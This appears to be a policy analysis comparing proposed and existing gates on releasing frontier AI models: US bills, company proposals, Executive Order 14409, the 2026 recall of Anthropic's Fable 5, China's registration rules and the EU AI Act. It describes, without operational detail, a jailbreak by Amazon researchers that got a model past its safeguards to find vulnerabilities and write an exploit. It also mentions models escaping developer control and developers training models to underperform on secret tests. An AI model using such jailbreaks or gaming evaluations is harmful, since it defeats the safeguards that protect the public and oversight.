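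But complying seems to mean taking part and supplying the material. The department would send the developer a formal risk report, but the ban on deployment doesn't depend on its findings, so a developer whose model did badly could apparently still release it. The bill uses testing mainly to gather evidence for a later system. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend permanent arrangements to Congress, including standards, certification and licensing. It would also have to draft options, "including potential nationalization", in case the tests suggested artificial superintelligence was likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

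The minimum fine of $1 million a day seems unlikely to deter the largest companies, although Biometric Update expects it to. A hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would pay less than 2 per cent of it if fined at that rate for a full year. Daniel Ho of Stanford University is concerned that testing before release cannot find every risk. He wants developers to report harmful incidents after release as well, but the bill has no standing system for that.

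Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that frontier models should have to pass tests to gain market access. A month earlier, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. According to the South African technology site TechCentral, Hassabis wants a standards body modelled on Finra, the private, industry-funded organisation that polices American securities firms under government oversight. AI companies would pay for the body, but independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board. It would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deception and other risks from autonomous behaviour. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

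At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This second stage would be a full licensing gate, with private examiners. It could not begin until somebody decided that the tests worked, and until then a developer could decline to take part. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the FCC, argues that international standards bodies in finance worked because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them.

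Hassabis would apply the tests to every frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights are open. TechCentral points out that he doesn't explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers to submit their models. The second stage could keep a Chinese company from selling access in the United States, but could do little about weights the company had already posted abroad.

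### A power to block without prior approval

Amodei used to support only transparency laws, because he thought rules written before the risks took shape would probably miss them. He now thinks the risks have arrived, and his main evidence is the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants regulation modelled on the FAA. Qualified third parties would have to test the models, and the government could block or reverse the release of those that posed unacceptable risks.

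Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the detailed proposal that accompanied the essay, would let a developer release a model without waiting for approval, and would give a government agency ways to act if something went wrong. This is less strict than the comparison with aircraft, which suggests that a model would stay off the market until somebody approved it.

The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months. Each developer would have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the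 law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, have access to the most capable models and publish a review.

Developers might look for the most lenient evaluator. To prevent this, Anthropic suggests the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. It also suggests exploring licences for evaluators, and leaves open whether a government agency might eventually do the evaluations itself.

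Under the framework, legislators could let the agency block a model or take other action if the developer had skipped a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from deploying further covered models until it corrected the violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Legislators could limit these powers by requiring the agency to go to court, with temporary measures or fast-tracked lawsuits for imminent dangers.

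One of the optional limits would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. This would protect developers from officials who dislike them, a danger that Amodei takes seriously. But if the agency's experts found a problem that the developer and the evaluator had both missed, the agency could not block the model because of it. The FAA similarly depended on Boeing over MCAS, though the evaluators in Anthropic's proposal would not work for the developer.

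### Licensing the auditor

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed proposal. Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill has three tiers, and a developer in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the lower ones. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office gives the computing threshold as 10^26 operations, including those used for later modifications of the model.

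| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an annual auditor; register |
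| Very large | Had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed organisation |

The Office of Rep. Obernolte defends the spending tests as a way to spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. But a company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test, so a developer that had spent $20 billion on training but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no audit and no licensed assessor. Anthropic's framework would cover that developer because either revenue or spending is enough to qualify.

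Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, and the fine for not having one is $10,000 a day. This registration requirement resembles a licence, but the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives the government no power to reject it because a model is dangerous.

The licence in the bill is for auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue it. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain how it would test whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The Under Secretary would approve the applicant only after finding every part of its plan adequate.

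An auditor could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives auditors a good reason to report problems in writing. But the developer chooses its auditor, and the bill protects licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

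Auditors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model could pass with a greater risk. The auditor would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its response, and the auditor another seven to say whether that response is adequate.

None of this has to happen before a release. A very large developer could train and launch a model between two reports, although the Under Secretary may order an extra assessment at any time. A bad report also does not stop a model by itself. The Under Secretary could write rules that require some corrective action, but the bill does not specify their content.

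The Secretary of Commerce could stop a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several things, such as helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending". Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, but the deaths could be many months away. A court might read the definition more strictly.

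The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, and could skip the usual notice if the danger left no time for it. Courts could not review the provisional order until a final one replaced it, unless the developer raised a constitutional claim. The orders could cover training and internal use as well as release, so the Secretary could act before a model reached the public. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

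WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes a separate bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, that would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to switch them off quickly. Without one, an order to switch off a model is of little use. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill at the same time as the FRONTIER Act.

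The FRONTIER Act would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any power outside the Act to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised shutdowns, but an official might get around it by giving a different reason. States could not impose new duties on developers for risk disclosure, third-party audits or incident reporting in this area, but they would keep laws on other subjects, such as child protection.

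The Under Secretary could narrow the Act's scope without a vote in Congress by raising the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. The computing threshold could therefore keep pace with larger training runs, but if developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer operations, only Congress could extend the Act to cover those models. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, subject to a vote in Congress. In its framework, Anthropic expects that a test of capabilities may eventually have to supplement the computing threshold.

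### Leaving the emergency stop to a judge

In October 2026 Anthropic circulated its own draft bill among members of Congress. Politico obtained the draft, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays Politico's account. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls.

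The harm thresholds match those in the FRONTIER Act, but the list of dangers is shorter. It omits chemical and nuclear weapons, as well as automated research, which Anthropic's June framework had included. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

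The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, even after concluding that the danger was imminent, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The draft would bar every other federal agency and official from halting a model on their own. It would also override state rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting.

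A president can pressure a cabinet secretary more easily than a judge, and Anthropic had reason to care about this after the events of June. But going to court takes time, and the judge would have to decide a technical question on which evaluators might disagree. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary issues the order first and defends it later. Wrongly stopping a safe model for a few weeks deprives its developer of sales and its customers of a service, but if officials are right that a model is dangerous, leaving it running for that long could do far more harm.

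Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Safety advocates were harsher. By 20 October, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise it.

A Senate bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune may have better prospects than either. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported that her sources saw it as the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. The senators were still drafting it in September. WLRN, citing Politico, adds that draft versions would make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating the harms of their models. This duty would not be a condition of market access.

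### A compulsory test that nobody can fail

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers of the most capable models to submit them for evaluation before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. This goes further than Executive Order 14409, which makes review voluntary. But CAISI would only recommend improvements. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response.

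Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines the proposal line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She concludes that the proposal isn't really a gate without a power to withhold permission, and compares it to a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure rule. Publicity and the threat of lawsuits might restrain a developer in most cases, but they would be least effective against the worst risks, because compensation cannot undo a catastrophe.

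The proposal also has Congress set a deadline for CAISI. If CAISI misses it for lack of staff or equipment, the developer may release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this would make the rule weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests either funding the agency to match its workload or replacing automatic permission with a short extension. An extension would give CAISI less reason to hurry, but a short one would delay developers only a little.

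OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs many sources of expertise and should not depend on a single gatekeeper. Khan accepts that keeping a government censor out of the decision has value. She is less convinced by OpenAI's plan to build a network of private auditors certified by CAISI. Such networks help when an agency has too many products to examine, but by her count there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff might start sooner and find it easier to stay independent.

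She also warns that developers could spend years under neither state nor federal rules if Congress overrides state laws before the federal rules are ready. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws once a federal framework covering the same risks is in place, but many of the federal tests don't exist yet. Anthropic's June framework partly addresses this by opposing preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the measures Anthropic proposes.

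| Proposal | Trigger | Examiner and evidence | Clock | What it licenses or can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 10^25 operations for a model; 10^17 a second for a data centre | National regulator reviews a risk plan | No deadline | Licenses training, data centres and applications |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 operations | Energy Department tests the model, with access to code and weights | Testing programme starts within 90 days of enactment | Bars release by developers that refuse to take part |
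| Hassabis | Frontier-class models from any country | Industry-funded body tests the model | Up to 30 days before release | Nothing at first; later, licenses the model |
| Anthropic's June framework | 10^25 operations, plus high revenue or spending | Independent evaluator reviews the risk report and has access to models | Risk report every six months | Agency or court can block models after a violation |
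| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger developers | Licensed auditor assesses the developer's safeguards | Report every six months or sooner | Licenses the auditor; Commerce Secretary can order an emergency stop |
| Anthropic's October draft | Frontier models and their developers | Registered evaluator assesses the developer and its models | 72 hours to report an imminent risk | Judge can order an emergency stop |
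| OpenAI | The most capable models | CAISI tests the model and its safeguards | Deadline set by Congress; release allowed if CAISI misses it | Nothing |

### One model under three proposals

Suppose a developer has trained a model called Heron with 4 × 10^26 operations. In the past three years the company has earned $9 billion and spent $15 billion on AI development. Heron can help a biologist make a dangerous virus in ways that no public source explains. Its filters block most such requests, but a skilled tester can get past them.

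Under the second stage of Hassabis's plan, the developer submits Heron 30 days before the planned launch. If the examiners get past the filters, Heron fails, and the developer has to fix the flaw before deploying it in the United States. If the examiners miss the flaw, Heron goes on sale with it.

Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI tests Heron before release. Suppose Congress allows 45 days for testing, and CAISI finds the flaw on day 40 and recommends better filters. The developer may follow the advice, or it may launch Heron anyway, publish the finding and explain why it disagrees. If two other companies submit models in the same month and CAISI runs out of time, Heron can go on sale before the government finishes testing it.

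Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer publishes a report on Heron and launches the model the same day. The licensed auditor can examine models in internal use, so it might have found the flaw earlier, but suppose it finds the flaw on day 10 and judges the risk imminent. It must then refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce by day 13. The Secretary serves a provisional order on day 14, and Heron goes offline.

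The developer then has until day 24 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 54. The provisional order lapses on day 59, so the Secretary has five days to issue a final order. If the Secretary doesn't issue one by then, Heron can return, and the government may not issue another provisional order on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after finding that the risk is still imminent.

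If the developer had posted Heron's weights on launch day, the day 14 order would bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with it, but not strangers who had already downloaded the model.

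## Which government gates do frontier models already face?

No American law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order making government review voluntary. But that same month, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back another. China requires companies to register chatbots they offer to the public. The European Union lets companies release models without permission but can restrict the models afterwards.

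| | What brings a model in | What the developer has to do | Does release have to wait? | Can the authority stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | A classified test of hacking ability | Nothing, but it may give the government early access | No | Not under the order |
| US export-control letter to Anthropic | The Commerce Department's judgement about named models | Get a licence before giving any foreign person access | Yes, for foreign users | Yes |
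| China's generative AI rules | A public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people | Assess the service's security and register it | In practice, yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Training with more than 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | Notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks | No | Yes, after release |

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

In April 2026 Anthropic announced it would at first offer its new model, Mythos, only to selected partners, so they could strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Much of it covers protecting government networks and finding software flaws, but Section 3 covers the release of new models.

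*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking abilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect classified networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". He must consult other officials, including the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but he makes the decision. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body, therefore controls which models are covered.

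Unlike the compute thresholds in most of the bills in Congress, a test of hacking ability can catch a dangerous model that took little computation to train. But developers can't determine on their own whether a model qualifies, because the threshold is secret, so the order lets them ask the government about models they are still developing. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

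A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The developer and the government choose the partners together, and the stated aim is to help protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

The order sets no date for public release, although news reports often describe the 30 days as a review before it. A developer that plans to give a model to its partners on 1 October could give the government access on 1 September, then wait a week or a year after October before selling the model to everyone else. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that a few companies and the White House could use this arrangement to keep the best models within a favoured group. This is possible because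 the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the early access can last. But the developer would lose most of its customers, so indefinite restriction is less likely for a model that it could sell safely.

The order sets no pass mark. It also states that Section 3 does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That statement applies only to Section 3, and another clause preserves federal agencies' existing legal authority. The order therefore did not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls against a model ten days later.

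### A framework that nobody has published

The agencies had until 1 August to turn the order into a working framework. On 3 August the White House said the framework was finished, and an official told reporters that companies would discuss it at a meeting the next day. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the official gave no details of what the framework contains.

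The framework isn't classified, but the government had not published it as of 13 October. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The companies most likely to be covered therefore know more about the rules than their smaller competitors do.

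The government has reasonable grounds for keeping the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on the test without making it less dangerous, and foreign intelligence services could learn which attacks worry the NSA. These reasons don't explain why the government has also withheld the unclassified details, such as who chooses the partners and what happens when officials and a developer disagree.

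The government was already testing frontier models before the order. Under earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, could access major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements didn't cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results. The new order could have the same gap in coverage, since a major developer may decline to take part.

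CAISI can test a model but has no authority to restrict it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, can restrict exports, but evaluating AI is not its main job. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* adds that CAISI has too little money and no confirmed director. In June 2026 the department used CAISI to test models and BIS to restrict them.

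### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same model with different safeguards. Fable was for general use and had strong filters against hacking requests, while Mythos had fewer filters and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

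The government's main concern was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only after "begging" Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. It objected that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, the same standard would essentially stop every frontier developer from releasing new models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to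 block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

Anthropic later tested the Amazon findings on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Withdrawing Fable does little good if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Over 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

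Anthropic was defending its own product, though, and the government never published its evidence. Fable had the same hacking skill as Mythos, and only its safeguards kept the public from using it. A more favourable reading of the government's decision is that a small breach worried officials because a larger one could expose that skill, even if the first vulnerabilities were trivial. Outsiders can't judge that argument without knowing how likely a larger breach was, and nobody has published an estimate.

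Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", though he would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI was responsible for assessments. Anthropic claims that CAISI has since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with a recall based on weak safeguards, though CAISI may have formed its view after 12 June.

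### How the models came back

The Commerce Department eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5, the model for ordinary customers, remained restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

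On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos and Fable, according to his public statement, which Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos remained limited to approved US organisations, now under an agreement rather than a licence requirement. Anthropic was still working with the government to expand access to partners at home and abroad.

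Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. But it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and sends those users to an older model. Customers have lost some usefulness for little safety if Anthropic is right that the original technique revealed nothing dangerous, but if the company is wrong, the recall fixed a real weakness within three weeks.

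Neither the companies nor the government had an agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily someone could find the technique. A jailbreak that exposes a flaw any cheap model can find would score low, at least for added capability. A published scale might help officials explain a future recall, although the companies drafting it have an interest in where its thresholds are set.

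### The argument over legal authority

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department that a company needs a licence for certain exports. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the Anthropic letter as a familiar method applied with unprecedented breadth, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

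The most detailed public account of the legal basis, the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

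Both grounds raise the question of whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. A customer of Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic's computers and gets text back, but never receives the model's weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that this kind of remote software use was not an export, and companies relied on those opinions. Congress is also considering the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would give BIS power over remote access. As Mayer Brown argues, such a bill would seem unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

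Another difficulty is that the law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify any item for which the models were necessary. Mayer Brown finds support in the public record for the government's worry about foreign military intelligence, given what these models can reportedly do. But that worry would more naturally justify controls on China and Russia than a ban on a Canadian accountant or a French engineer working for Anthropic in California.

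Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued the government over the directive. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company claimed, among other things, that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. The company dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers reported in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The case therefore left open whether the directive was legal, and the government could send a similar letter again.

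Is-informed letters appeal to officials partly because they are fast. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export-licence applications. Kessler told Congress that an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal approval, and that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

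The Atlantic Council proposes that BIS restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. An emergency order would require evidence of broad, continuing harm, go to congressional committees within 48 hours and expire after 30 days unless the government had new evidence. The Fable recall lasted less than 30 days, so the expiry rule would not have shortened it. The written finding would have mattered more because it would have given Anthropic something specific to contest.

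### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. It had shown its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government and had been working with officials since before the Anthropic directive. In late June, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked it to limit the first release to a small set of partners. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

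On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group. Sam Altman, its chief executive, posted that this was "bad news" and that the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described the customers as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios went further, reporting that the government had approved them. Sharing a customer list with the government could be quite different in law from getting its approval, but the difference may matter little to a company hoping to avoid a letter like Anthropic's.

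CAISI then tested the model further, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after a limited stage of 13 days.

OpenAI objected to the process but cooperated. It argued that restricted access kept good tools from ordinary users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems, and should not become the long-term default. It called the arrangement a short-term step while it helped develop a repeatable process under the executive order. OpenAI also had its own safety reasons for caution. In its tests, GPT-5.6 could find bugs in web browsers but did not produce a complete working attack without help. The company said uncertainty about how people might use or combine the model was one reason for a phased release.

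The White House rejected the term "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. This is probably right as a description of the law. Just Security argues that the government could not create a compulsory permit for AI models without a statute to support it, and Executive Order 14409 cites none.

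But de facto licensing depends on what developers do, and OpenAI waited. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to everyone else. The Center is a left-leaning advocacy group sharply critical of Trump, and the article's author, Adam Conner, also wrote the Lawfare article on the unpublished framework, so the two aren't independent sources. Kessler gave better evidence when a congressman asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward. He replied that any company ignoring the order's pathway now knew that BIS had other "tools at our disposal" for restricting its models.

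Developers therefore had good reason not to treat the government's requests that summer as purely voluntary. It is less clear whether this has become settled practice. The two episodes happened within four weeks, before the framework was ready, and only OpenAI's involved a wait before general release. A published record of which models the government has reviewed, how long each review took and whether any developer ignored a request would answer the question, but none exists.

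The threat may also weaken the voluntary system it is supposed to support. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can lead to enforcement. A developer that finds a serious flaw would then weigh the benefit of government help against the risk of a recall.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

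A few days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The Force has 120 days to report, so its conclusions should arrive early in 2027, after the companies' December deadline for their commitments.

The accord doesn't make a developer wait for an answer before releasing a model, so it isn't a licensing gate. Auditors might still influence a release if a company's board takes them seriously. Clayton's appointment can't by itself create a power to refuse a model, but he could help coordinate the powers agencies already have, including the export controls that BIS used in June. His appointment also gives the intelligence agencies a second central role in AI policy, alongside the NSA's control over which models are covered.

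### China's registration of generative AI

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have applied to services for the public in mainland China since 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them with six other bodies. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, these requirements cover most general-purpose chatbots.

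The Cyberspace Administration had published a stricter draft in April 2023. The final measures narrowed it in several ways.

| | April 2023 draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a security assessment | Anyone offering generative AI to the public | Only services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| When | Before offering the service | No timing stated |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
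| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Retraining or other measures, with no fixed deadline |
| Users' identity | Providers must collect real identities | No separate requirement |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No separate fines |

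The final text also exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, which covers a company's internal tools and most laboratory research. Some of the other changes have less effect than they appear to, because other laws can still require real names or impose fines. The changes to accuracy and training data matter more. The draft would have put every provider in breach, because no developer could guarantee that a language model's output would always be true.

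In practice, the authorities use registration as a gate for generative AI. Baidu, for example, opened its Ernie chatbot to the general public at the end of August 2023, after getting approval. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 generative AI services. The written rules look more like notification than licensing. The final measures omit the draft's requirement to apply for an assessment before launch, and the general rules on algorithms allow companies to register within ten working days after a service starts.

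*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document of February 2024, sets out tests for companies to run on their models. A company assembles at least 2,000 test questions and checks a random sample of at least 1,000 answers, of which at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. It also assembles questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those sampled. To discourage companies from making models refuse everything, the document sets another list of questions, including some about Chinese politics and culture, of which the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent.

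These numbers give applicants a clearer target than anything the US government has published. But the Chinese gate mainly covers the content a service shows to the public, especially political content. A model could pass it and still be very good at hacking. The measures also wouldn't cover a company that trained a dangerous model and used it only internally. China's experience shows that a government can run a compulsory gate for hundreds of AI services, but it provides little evidence of how well such a gate would catch the dangers that prompted the American order.

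### The EU's power to restrict a model after release

The European Union's *AI Act* (2024) lets companies put general-purpose models on the European market without prior approval, although they must meet certain duties. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

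The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. This can happen during training, and the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply before launch. It must also evaluate the model (including by having testers attack it), reduce any systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Developers that follow a voluntary code of practice also give the Commission a safety report by the time they release the model, but they don't need its approval to release it.

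The Commission's powers become stronger once a model is on the market. It can request documents, and if these are insufficient it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can seek access to the model through an API or to its source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce that risk. Where "necessary and appropriate", it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

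A developer that doesn't comply with a request from the Commission can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Before making a request, the Commission may start a structured dialogue with the developer, who can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. EU courts can review the fines.

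The Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. If it had received the Amazon report about Fable 5, it could have asked Anthropic for information, tested the safeguards and then sought a restriction, which would probably have taken longer than an evening. Anthropic would have known in advance which law applied and what the Commission could do. But if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as American officials feared, attackers could have used it throughout the investigation.

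## What do security agencies change in a licensing regime?

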